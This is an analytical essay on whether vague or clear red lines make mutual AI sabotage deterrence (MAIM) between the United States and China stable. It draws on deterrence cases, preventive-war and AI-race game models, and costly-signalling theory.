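In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a laboratory experiment on climate change in which groups of people lost money if they did not jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When the players knew how much was enough, they nearly always cooperated, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed. The setting is quite different from a threat between two states, because nobody chose the threshold and each player could hope that others would pay. But the result suggests that people cope better with uncertainty about the consequence than with uncertainty about the threshold.

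### Has a vague threat protected the American power grid?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity "can be an asset" and that MAIM doesn't need exact red lines from the start. Their main example is the deterrence of cyberattacks on the power grid. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American grid.

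Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid help to test this claim. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours, and in December 2016 another attack blacked out part of Kyiv. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both. Russia could therefore attack a grid and was willing to, at least in a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. This fits the view that American nuclear threats deterred a similar attack on the United States, but there are other explanations. Russia was already fighting in Ukraine and had much less to gain from a blackout in the United States. Even without a nuclear threat, it would also have had to fear other American retaliation.

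In the other case, American agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden inside the networks of American infrastructure operators, including energy and water companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis. China denied involvement. If the agencies were right, a vague threat did not deter China from acquiring the ability to disrupt these services, though it may have deterred China from using it.

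That is a serious problem for the analogy, because MAIM is meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, while the grid example involves an attack. Everyone would notice a blackout within seconds, even if they didn't know exactly how large it had to be to justify nuclear war. Lonergan reports a similar pattern in cyber conflict more generally. Great powers have had trouble deterring each other from developing and using malicious cyber tools, but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular contexts.

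Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often use words like "reasonable" and still influence behavior. But a driver unsure what reasonable care means can look at past judgments, and a court will settle any dispute. Washington and Beijing have no such court or past cases. Hendrycks and Khoja rely instead on continuing talks in which each state would explain how it would react to particular developments. They accept that a line at "AGI" would be too vague to be useful. If the talks failed, early sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. Overt sabotage would do this better than covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for a technical fault.

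They are right that deterrence doesn't strictly require exact lines. But the talks they propose would steadily make the lines less vague, so they treat vagueness mainly as a starting point.

### Taiwan, France and Iraq

American policy on Taiwan is probably the most successful case of deliberate vagueness. Successive administrations have declined to commit to fighting for the island, and China has not invaded it. The policy aims to make Beijing fear American intervention and to keep Taipei from declaring independence on the assumption that the United States would rescue it.

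It is hard to know how much US vagueness has helped deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. For decades China lacked the ships to carry one out, and a war would have badly damaged its trade. The United States has also been vague only about how it would respond to an invasion, which would be easy to recognize. The policy has been less effective at deterring smaller military actions. Chinese military aircraft now regularly cross the median line of the Taiwan Strait, which they once mostly avoided. The AI problem looks more like those flights than like an invasion.

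French presidents say that nuclear weapons protect the country's "vital interests", but do not list these interests, because a list would tell an enemy what it could attack safely. In 2020 Emmanuel Macron said that these interests had a European dimension, which left Poland, the Baltic states and Russia to work out what he meant. France fits the case in the hidden-line example where vagueness should deter best, because the line is hidden and the penalty for crossing it is heavy. France also reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning shot, which gives a president an option between protesting and destroying cities. An AI power that was equally vague but could not threaten such a heavy penalty would gain much less from its vagueness.

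The American warning to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War is more instructive, because Saddam Hussein defied part of it. On 9 January President George H. W. Bush wrote to him that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations, or supported terrorism against the coalition. He did not say what the United States would do. Sagan has shown from the memoirs of senior American officials that Bush had already decided against nuclear retaliation, even for a chemical attack.

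Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons. The former head of its military intelligence later said that the regime had been certain of an American nuclear response, and other Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors much the same. Sagan gives reasons to doubt them. Saddam benefited from appearing to be the victim of nuclear threats, and blaming those threats was less embarrassing than admitting that he had feared losing power. The clearest part of the American threat may have had the most effect. Secretary of State James Baker had explicitly told the Iraqi foreign minister that the United States would remove the regime if Iraq used such weapons.

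The strongest evidence against the letter's effectiveness is that Iraq committed the other two acts. Iraqi forces set fire to the oil fields, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets. The same vague warning covered all three acts and prevented at most one. Perhaps Saddam guessed that only chemical or biological weapons would bring the heaviest penalty. If so, his beliefs about what America cared about mattered more than the letter's wording.

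Sagan also argues that, once the memoirs had revealed the bluff, American officials in a future crisis would feel they had to make their nuclear threats more explicit so that an adversary would not assume they were bluffing again. A state can probably rely on the same vague words only so many times before others compare them with what it did.

### Being vague about one's own strength

A few years later Saddam was deliberately vague about his own weapons. By the late 1990s Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought his enemies would attack if they were certain. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, built a model of this strategy, which they call "deterrence by doubt". In their model, rivals are unsure what weapons a state has, rather than which acts it will punish.

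In the model, a big power doesn't know whether a small power has advanced weapons, and the small power can refuse the inspections that would reveal this. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never wants to attack, a hawk, who always does, or an opportunist, who wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. If inspections reveal everything, an opportunist will want to attack an unarmed state, so that state has a strong reason to arm. If it can refuse inspections, doubt about its weapons protects it, and it has less reason to arm.

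To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the small state would lose 50 if attacked while unarmed and 30 if attacked while armed. The big power's leader has a 10% chance of being a hawk, a 40% chance of being an opportunist and a 50% chance of being a dove. A weapons programme costs 3 and has an even chance of working.

- With full disclosure, an unarmed state faces a 50% chance of attack and an expected loss of 25. An armed one faces only the hawks and an expected loss of 3. Weapons are therefore worth 22, and an even chance of getting them is worth 11, much more than the programme costs.
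- With no disclosure, the big power's decision can't depend on weapons it doesn't see. Weapons then only reduce the damage of an attack, by 20. If *p* is the chance of attack, an even chance of getting weapons is worth 10*p*, so the programme pays only if *p* is greater than 30%.

When weapons are neither very cheap nor very expensive, ambiguity can make the small state so much less likely to arm that even the opportunists in the big power are better off not knowing whether it has. If weapons are very cheap, the small state will probably build them anyway, and opportunists would rather have inspections. If weapons are very expensive, it won't build them even when inspectors reveal everything, and the usual case for transparency is correct.

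Doubt about whether a state is armed has to be partly justified, since nobody would fear a state that never armed. It can also lead an opportunist to attack an armed state that he would have left alone if he had known. Saddam's bluff ended worse, with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified by citing weapons he did not have.

In one version of the model, only the opportunist demands inspections, because his decision depends on the results. The dove and the hawk have already made up their minds, so they prefer to send conciliatory messages and discourage the small state from arming. If this carries over to AI, a Chinese demand to inspect American data centres might mean that Beijing had not yet decided what to do. Conciliatory words would be harder to interpret, because a state planning sabotage would also have reason to use them.

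A country that is behind in AI might try deterrence by doubt, hiding how far behind it is so that rivals do not exploit its weakness. But it may have more than one rival. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state facing one adversary that would attack if it were weak and another that would attack if it were growing strong. Being vague can be the best policy for that state, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

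Under MAIM, growing strength becomes the main danger. Baliga and Sjöström left the case of a weapon built in several steps for later work, but noted that a state might be vulnerable to attack after completing some steps and safe once it had completed them all. An AI project on its way to full automation would be in that position. If its government let rivals believe it might be nearly finished, it could provoke sabotage that the same doubt might have prevented a year later.

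## When does uncertainty about a threshold lead to a preventive attack?

A government that suspects a rival's AI project is nearly finished can sabotage it or try to make a deal. Any attack has drawbacks for the attacker, and the rival would give up something to avoid one, so there is nearly always a deal that both governments would prefer to fighting. Political scientists have studied why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal, and their explanations help identify which kinds of uncertainty are dangerous.

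### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon set out the puzzle of why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 10 units of value for each. Fighting is worth 50 units to the first state and 30 to the second. Both would do better with any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 units, because they would share the 20 units that war would destroy.

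One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. Beijing might be willing to sabotage an American project, but it would make the same threat if it were bluffing. Washington could therefore let its companies continue past the point at which Beijing would fight, even though it would have stopped them if it had known where that point was.

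His other main explanation is the commitment problem, a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit future strength. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even if neither government has secrets.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows how an expected loss of power can lead to a preventive attack. Two states share 100 units of benefits each year. If they fight in either year, each side loses 10 units and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 20%. The rising state could hand over all 100 units this year, but next year it would only have to offer what the declining state could get by fighting, 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Peace is worth at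 most 100 + 10 = 110 to the declining state, so it attacks.

Both states would be better off if the rising state promised the declining state 40 units next year and kept its word. The declining state would get 140 units in total, and the rising state would get 60 instead of the 50 it could expect from a war this year. But the rising state could expect 70 from fighting next year, so it would have a reason to break the promise, and the declining state knows this. If the shift in power were smaller, and the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could count on 40 units without any promise and would keep the peace.

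Clearer thresholds and better monitoring can reduce the danger from private information, but they do much less to solve the commitment problem. If everyone agreed that an American company would automate its research next March, and that the United States could dictate terms to China from then on, that clarity would mainly help Beijing decide when to attack.

### Progress that a rival can hide

In Powell's basic account, power shifts without either state choosing it, as might happen through economic growth. But states usually have to choose to build a new weapon, and they may be able to hide that choice. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, adds both the choice and the possibility of hiding it.

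Debs and Monteiro found that if a rival can see perfectly whether a state is arming, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from arming, so neither the shift in power nor the war takes place. This requires that the attack would harm the rival less than the shift would. If the state can hide its work, it may try to finish a weapon before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it will sometimes attack a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

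Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. States will launch an effective attack on weaker suspicion, and fear of such an attack discourages others from arming, so a larger share of the suspected states are innocent. In their case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues present the ease of disabling a data centre as a reason to expect stable deterrence. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, it could also mean that more of the sabotage falls on companies that had stayed below the threshold.

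In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied technologies whose arrival date nobody can predict. They found that if one state already has such a technology, war is more likely when its rival is likely to get it too, and when that would shift power substantially and have lasting effects. If neither state has it, war is more likely when one is much better placed to get it first, and when both expect to fight once one of them does. A close race between the United States and China might therefore be safer in this respect than a lopsided one.

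*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a single weapons programme over time while another state watches it through unreliable intelligence. The watching state can tolerate an early programme because it can still attack later. Once it believes the programme is nearly complete, it has to choose between attacking and offering concessions for an agreement. It may act too early if misleading signals make a distant programme look close, or too late if the programme finishes while the intelligence still indicates years of work ahead.

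In all of these models, the watching state knows what the finished weapon is, though it may not know whether the rival is arming or how far along it is. Governments lack that knowledge with AI. Beijing could have an accurate account of every experiment at an American company and still not know how close the company was to a decisive strategic advantage, or whether such an advantage was possible.

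### How sure does a government have to be?

The decision to attack can be reduced to a rough rule. An attack pays if

*b* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

where *b* is the government's belief that the rival has crossed the line (as a probability), *s* is the chance that the attack works, *L* is the loss it would avert and *c* is its cost, including retaliation.

In the earlier example of imperfect intelligence, a single alarm led the government to believe there was a 31% chance that its rival had crossed the threshold. If the crossing would cause a loss of 100 and an attack would cause a loss of 25, an attack that is sure to work is worthwhile because it averts an expected loss of 31, even though the rival has probably not crossed the threshold. An attack with only a 50% chance of working averts an expected loss of 15.5, so it is not worthwhile. The government's belief would have to be above 25% to justify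 the first attack and above 50% to justify the second.

Doubt about whether an attack would work therefore restrains a government, but doubt about whether a rival has crossed the threshold can make an attack more or less likely. If Beijing would otherwise have been nearly certain that an American project had crossed the threshold, weaker evidence would make an attack less likely. If it would otherwise have been confident that the project was harmless, weaker evidence could raise the probability it assigns to a crossing from 3% to 31% and make an attack look worthwhile. Most projects are presumably harmless, so uncertainty about crossing probably creates more reasons to attack than it removes.

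A government can also wait for more evidence, if it will still be able to attack later. Suppose a second, independent report is due next month, and its source catches 80% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 20% of cases without one. Attacking now is worth 100*b* − 25, where *b* is the probability the government assigns to a crossing. Waiting, and then attacking only if the second report is also an alarm, is worth 65*b* − 5. At *b* = 0.31, attacking now is worth 6 and waiting is worth about 15, so waiting is better.

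But the rival may become invulnerable during that month. If the probability of this is *w*, waiting is worth only (1 − *w*)(65*b* − 5), so the government attacks sooner.

| Chance that the window closes before the next report | Belief needed to attack now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 25% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 28% |
| 100% | 25% |

When the government fears that it will soon lose the chance to attack, it requires less than half as much certainty. This can happen without any change in the rival's project, if an adviser persuades the president that next month will be too late. Defensive measures could have the same effect. If Washington announced that its companies' most important research would soon move to a site that no missile or hacker could reach, Beijing might decide to act on the evidence it had.

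The loss is the hardest number to estimate. If a government thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival's AI would do it no harm and a 10% chance that the harm would be 1,000, the expected loss is 100, and the calculation above is unchanged. A scenario that most officials think unlikely can therefore determine the result if the harm is large enough.

Fearon makes a similar complaint in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that if people may attribute to AI any power that the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to immediately destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He uses this to argue for limits on what people imagine AI could do, but a frightened government might see it as a reason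 to attack.

### What sabotage costs and what it achieves

The rule treats an attack as a single decision with one fixed downside. But a state could attack an AI programme in many ways, from firing missiles to corrupting an engineer. In the collection edited at RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller notes that some of these attacks would need very little investment, which weakens a defence that relies on making success unlikely. An attacker has little reason to forgo such an attempt, even if it will probably fail.

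In the invented units used above, suppose a covert intrusion means a loss of 2 for the attacker and has a 10% chance of stopping the project. The intrusion is worthwhile at any belief above 20%, which is lower than the 25% required for the attack that was sure to work but meant a much larger loss. Uncertainty about AI thresholds might therefore lead to frequent, small and mostly unsuccessful sabotage long before it led to war.

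Mueller points out that an attack subtle enough to hide or deny may also do less damage. No state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and disabling an industry spread over so many sites would take far more than a few precise strikes. If an attack only delayed the project, averting 20 of the 100 units of loss but causing the attacker 25, the attacker would be better off not attacking, even if it were certain that the rival had crossed the threshold.

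Still, Mueller does not find small attacks reassuring, because a small war can turn into a large one. There must be some level of sabotage below which a nuclear threat is not believable, but the two sides may not know in advance what that level is. A government that thinks it is making a minor and deniable move could misjudge how the other side will see it.

The threat to respond in kind may not do much to deter an attack either. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If Chinese hackers destroyed a leading American project and the United States destroyed a weaker Chinese one in return, Beijing might consider this a good result. To deter the attack, Washington would have to threaten something other than Chinese AI, and Beijing might doubt that Washington would escalate that far.

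Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise the more basic objection to MAIM that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from attacking keeps its cities. A state that obeys a MAIM threat gives up its most advanced AI, while a state that defies the threat loses it only if the sabotage succeeds. If sabotage fails one time in five and a completed project is worth 100, defiance has an expected value of 20, minus the cost of the project, so the state might as well try.

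Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of MAIM helps to answer this question. Losing its supply of advanced AI hardware would hurt a state more than halting voluntarily, because the state also needs that hardware for ordinary purposes. Inspections obtained under the threat of sabotage could also give a complying state some assurance that its rival had stopped. If states set the MAIM threshold at fully autonomous research, a complying state would still have a large and profitable AI industry.

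The answer works fairly well if the threshold is clear enough for a company to know what it may keep. If the threshold were hidden, a cautious state would give up more, as in the earlier example, and the loss from halting would again approach the loss from sabotage.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND critique of MAIM, repeats the warning that the critical moment for an attack would be so hard to recognise that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other with near paranoia. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also prevent the strike, so both would have a reason to hurry.

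This disagreement is partly about the first column of the table. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time for several more intelligence reports and keep the belief needed for an attack relatively high. Their critics think a government could not be sure of having that time. A slow recursion would reassure a government only if the government knew it was slow.

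### Would an AI lead be worth a war?

In Powell's account, a declining state attacks because it expects its bargaining position to collapse. In a 2025 chapter, Fearon argues that AI would not cause such a collapse for a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. He says nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into something more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a richer and better-armed opponent.

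His example is North Korea. It has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it, and far greater wealth and weaponry have not noticeably helped the United States make it disarm. This would still be true if AI made the American economy several times larger. A state leading in AI could escape the auction only by destroying an opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike or by building a nearly perfect defence.

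Fearon expects neither to work reliably. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not give its owner a trustworthy estimate of the odds. The target could respond with decoys, better isolation of its command systems, or missiles that change course unpredictably. If missile defence became excellent, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country instead. (This would restore deterrence in a way that few people would find comforting.)

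In terms of the strike rule, Fearon thinks an attack would avert a much smaller loss than the one assumed in MAIM. Resilience could reduce that loss further. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand rapid advances in adversaries' AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it. If such preparation cut the loss from 100 to 50, the belief needed to justify an attack that is sure to succeed but does the attacker 25 in harm would rise from 25% to 50%.

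Fearon's argument covers only what one state could do to another with AI. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. Second-strike forces do not deter accidents, so his argument does not weaken a government's reason to attack if it wants to stop a rival from losing control of its AI. He also accepts that AI could slightly improve a first strike before the target had adapted. He thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely even then, but sees more danger from mutual fear during an intense crisis.

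In his chapter, Mueller argues that a government could attack because it believed its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. He considers preventive attack the route to war most closely connected with the AI race, and mentions Japan in 1941, whose strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively might plausibly feel similar desperation.

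Mueller is nevertheless fairly optimistic that major war can be avoided. Great powers can see that such a war would be very costly, leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks, and deterrence has worked in many cases. China's leaders might not even want to stop American progress, since they could let American companies do the expensive exploration, steal or copy the results, and expect to put them to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AI that a private company had built. Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

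There is a strong case that a large preventive war is unlikely, because a government would first have to believe that AI will transform power, that its rival is about to develop such AI, that an attack would do more than delay the rival, and that the rival's response would not be disastrous. If these beliefs were independent and each had a one-in-three chance, all four would hold about once in 80 cases. They are not really independent, though, because a leader who accepts an alarming theory about AI may adopt several of them at once. The argument also applies much less to small-scale sabotage.

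In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that uncertainty might discourage an attack. They expect the leading powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. Even a state that was ahead could not be sure how large its lead was or how long it would last, which would make drastic action less attractive. Their main evidence is China's rapid progress, including DeepSeek's, despite export controls.

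The argument applies most clearly to a leading state tempted to exploit its advantage. A following state might draw the same conclusion and decide that it could catch up, but it might also take the uncertainty to mean that the lead could be permanent. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that commercial incentives will make breakthroughs fairly visible. METR's examination of Anthropic is a reason to be cautious about that assumption, because outsiders learned of the possible acceleration months after it may have happened.

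Two other contributors, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about which period is the most dangerous. Kreps thinks the main risk comes from a long stretch of ambiguity before AGI arrives, in which states misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions, so she suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety. He also argues that a state which thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first.

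Kreps's proposal would shorten the time in which a mistaken attack could happen, but in the table a faster race also means fewer reports before the window closes. The proposal would help only if transparency improved at least as quickly as the technology. Her argument supports transparency better than it supports speed, and speed tends to reduce transparency because companies in a hurry have more secrets to protect and less time to explain what they are doing.

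### Three models of the race

Formal models can test whether such arguments are internally consistent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two identical states that each want to deploy artificial general intelligence before the other. In the paper, "preemption" means deploying first, and neither state can attack.

The first state to deploy pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the other state receives a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected results are

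first state: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second state: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Both lines include the same catastrophe term, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 50%, *D* is 100 and the second state gets nothing. Each state prefers to go first if the AI is worth more than 20, but the first state can expect a gain only if the AI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the AI is worth 60, for example, the first state expects to lose 30 and the second expects to lose 50, so each tries to be first.

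Doubling the size of the catastrophe to 200 raises the upper value from 120 to 220 and leaves the lower one at 20. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the suicide region and does not slow the race. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state can avoid the catastrophe by holding back, so a worse war is a better deterrent.

The race gets worse when each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If each thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, and the harm from a catastrophe stays at the original 100, each will want to be first even if the AI is worth almost nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" because each state believes it is protecting the world from the other.

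The result depends on each state considering only two options, going first or letting its rival go first. The catastrophe doesn't affect this choice because someone will deploy in either case. If both states held back when the AI was worth 60, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 30. Tan leaves this option out by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the second state received 40% of the value, each would want to be first only if the AI were worth more than 100, instead of more than 20. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons gives reason to expect that a nuclear-armed second state would keep a good deal of the value.

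Tan's discussion of monitoring is more relevant to thresholds. If a state can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy, it can take time over safety. Near the end, the same visibility could set off a sprint, because a state that sees its rival about to win may release an unsafe system of its own. Tan predicts this but does not derive it from the equations, and the prediction assumes that both states know roughly where the finishing line is. Uncertainty about the line might make the final sprint less intense but make states nervous earlier.

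Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result with a simpler game. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them gets artificial general intelligence. They share the same information and view of the risks. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived danger, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived danger is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

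A greater danger makes restraint easier in Abraham and colleagues' game but has no effect on the race in Tan's. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' game have not started to race and can still choose to cooperate, while those in Tan's assume that the rival is going ahead. Governments might be in the first situation if they discuss limits before either thinks the other is about to deploy, and might be in the second a year later.

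The third model allows attacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other.

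Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from a breakthrough, repeated rounds of play and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition is destabilizing here, although the prospect of future punishment encourages cooperation in many games, probably because such punishment means little if one round could settle the contest for good. In the last version, the danger of misuse, loss of control and proliferation accumulates as the race continues, which could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

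In Root's first game, each side sabotages the other because of the payoffs, not because of a misunderstanding, so a clearer red line would prevent sabotage only if it changed those payoffs. The game therefore offers little support for the view that ambiguity causes conflict. Debs and Monteiro's model does support that view, because its wars depend on hidden decisions. So does Bas and Coe's second model, in which intelligence about a programme's progress can be wrong.

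Abraham and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a discontinuous change and assume that one country gets it first, so everyone can recognise the end of the race. In Tan's game, the players know the value of the AI and the chance that it is safe. These assumptions make the mathematics manageable but remove the disagreement two governments would have over a gradual increase in automation. Neither game can show how often states would attack by mistake, because the players cannot attack and have no differing evidence to misread.

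The payoffs in all three models are assumptions that the models cannot test. The players race if the state that comes second gets nothing, but cooperation becomes possible if both fear the technology more than they want the lead. Exercises with human players can reveal misunderstandings that the equations leave out, but the players' own countries are not at risk, and the organisers decide what an attack would achieve.

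The models also treat each country as one player. But an American company might continue after Washington wanted it to stop, or stop without telling anyone. A two-player game would represent either action as a choice by the United States, and Beijing might make roughly the same mistake.

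## How can a state make its red line, or its restraint, believable?

To persuade a rival that a threat or promise is sincere, a state usually has to do something it would not do if it were lying. If Beijing announced that it would sabotage any American project that fully automated AI research, Washington would learn little from the words alone, because a bluffing government could say the same. An American promise never to use AI to dominate China would have the same weakness.

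Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can convey information even when it is only words, because it changes how the other state sees the state making it. If Beijing privately warned Washington about automated research, Washington might harden its data centres or tighten its chip controls. A Chinese government that cared little about automated research would probably not take that risk, so the warning would be some evidence that it cares. But a government that has decided to attack may prefer to keep quiet. In some versions of Trager's model, war happens because resolved states choose not to reveal their resolve. Beijing's silence about its AI red lines is therefore only weak evidence that it has none.

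### What a bluffing state would not do

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A state *sinks costs* when it takes an expensive step up front, such as mobilizing troops, and bears the expense whatever happens later. It *ties its hands* when it ensures that it will suffer if it doesn't carry out its threat, typically because voters would punish a leader who backed down.

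Some invented numbers show how each works. Stopping an American AI project is worth 40 units to a resolved Chinese government and 10 to an unconcerned one. Sabotage would succeed, but either government would lose 25 units by carrying it out. If the Americans ignored a threat, the resolved government would attack and gain a net 15, while the unconcerned one would do nothing and get 0. If the Americans believed the threat and stopped, the resolved government would get 40 and the unconcerned one 10, so being believed is worth an extra 25 to the resolved government but only 10 to the unconcerned one. If Beijing visibly gives up 15 units to back its threat, Washington should believe it, because only the resolved government gains by giving up that much.

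Chinese leaders might also publicly pledge to attack, knowing they would lose 20 at home if they broke the pledge. The resolved government risks nothing by pledging, since it would attack anyway. If the unconcerned government pledged and the Americans went ahead, it would lose 20 by backing down but only 15 by attacking, so a pledge made as a bluff would lead it to attack. It should therefore avoid pledging unless it is fairly sure that the Americans will stop.

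States do not bluff in Fearon's model. He concludes that leaders generally do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, because they lose nothing if the threat works, but that tying their hands carries a greater risk of war because backing down would then hurt them.

Military preparations often make a threat more believable in two ways. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state has to pay for a mobilization whatever happens, and that mobilizing also makes fighting more attractive by raising the state's chance of winning. States can still bluff in his model. AI sabotage is harder to use as a signal, because Beijing most needs to hide the preparations that would best prove its resolve.

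### Costs that come later and costs that a state can recover

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies signals by when a state pays for them and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. This gives four combinations, two of which are missing from Fearon's scheme. *Installment costs*, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory, fall due in the future whatever the state does. A state pays *reducible costs* at once but can offset them later by keeping its word. Bomb shelters are an example, because they reduce the harm to the state if it carries out a threat to fight.

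| Signal | When the state pays | Does the payment depend on what it does later? | How Beijing might use it to support an AI red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Cancels a valuable technology deal in protest |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it backs down | Pledges in public to respond |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Commits itself to ten years of funding for an agency that watches American AI |
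| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it carries out the threat | Stores spare chips and back-up power in case Washington retaliates |

Reducible costs may explain why some inexpensive gestures seem to work. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This did little for his chances of winning a war, but it would have reduced American losses. Shortly before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to propose a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. Quek counts these preparations as a reducible cost. The report's influence is hard to judge because Khrushchev learned at about the same time that American forces had gone on higher alert and that an intervention in Cuba might be close.

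Quek also tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the signals, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than no cost, but a cost of 2 did not. For the fourth, reducible costs, even a cost of 2 helped. But the participants knew exactly what the signal had cost and what it was for. If China stockpiled chips, Washington would have to guess whether China was preparing for retaliation or for the next round of export controls.

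*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples that are mostly about reassurance. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test AI models, or sink costs by building facilities for the tests. Keeping track of the chips in data centres would be an installment cost, and investing in more interpretable AI models would be a reducible one. A rival would learn very little from some of these. A company that wants a reliable product will pay for testing anyway, so its spending doesn't show that it is giving anything up.

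### The danger of a clear pledge

The clearer a pledge is, the more it matters that the line is in the right place. Suppose Beijing publicly promises to sabotage any American project that runs more than 50,000 AI agents without human direction, and a drug company then uses 60,000 of them to search for antibiotics. China's own experts agree that the project is harmless. Beijing would still lose 25 by attacking, and the attack would now achieve nothing. If Beijing would lose 20 by breaking the pledge, it backs down and accepts that loss, along with some loss of credibility. If it would lose 30, it attacks even though the project is harmless.

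A vaguer pledge would have let Beijing say that drug research didn't count, but it would also have been less convincing.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders understand this danger and therefore rarely tie their hands. They fear "the wrong war", one they would have stayed out of if free to choose. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a member stay out of an ally's war. Leaders prefer to sink costs, which shows that they care without obliging them to fight. One exception he gives seems to support their caution. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson believed that an alliance bound him to defend South Vietnam.

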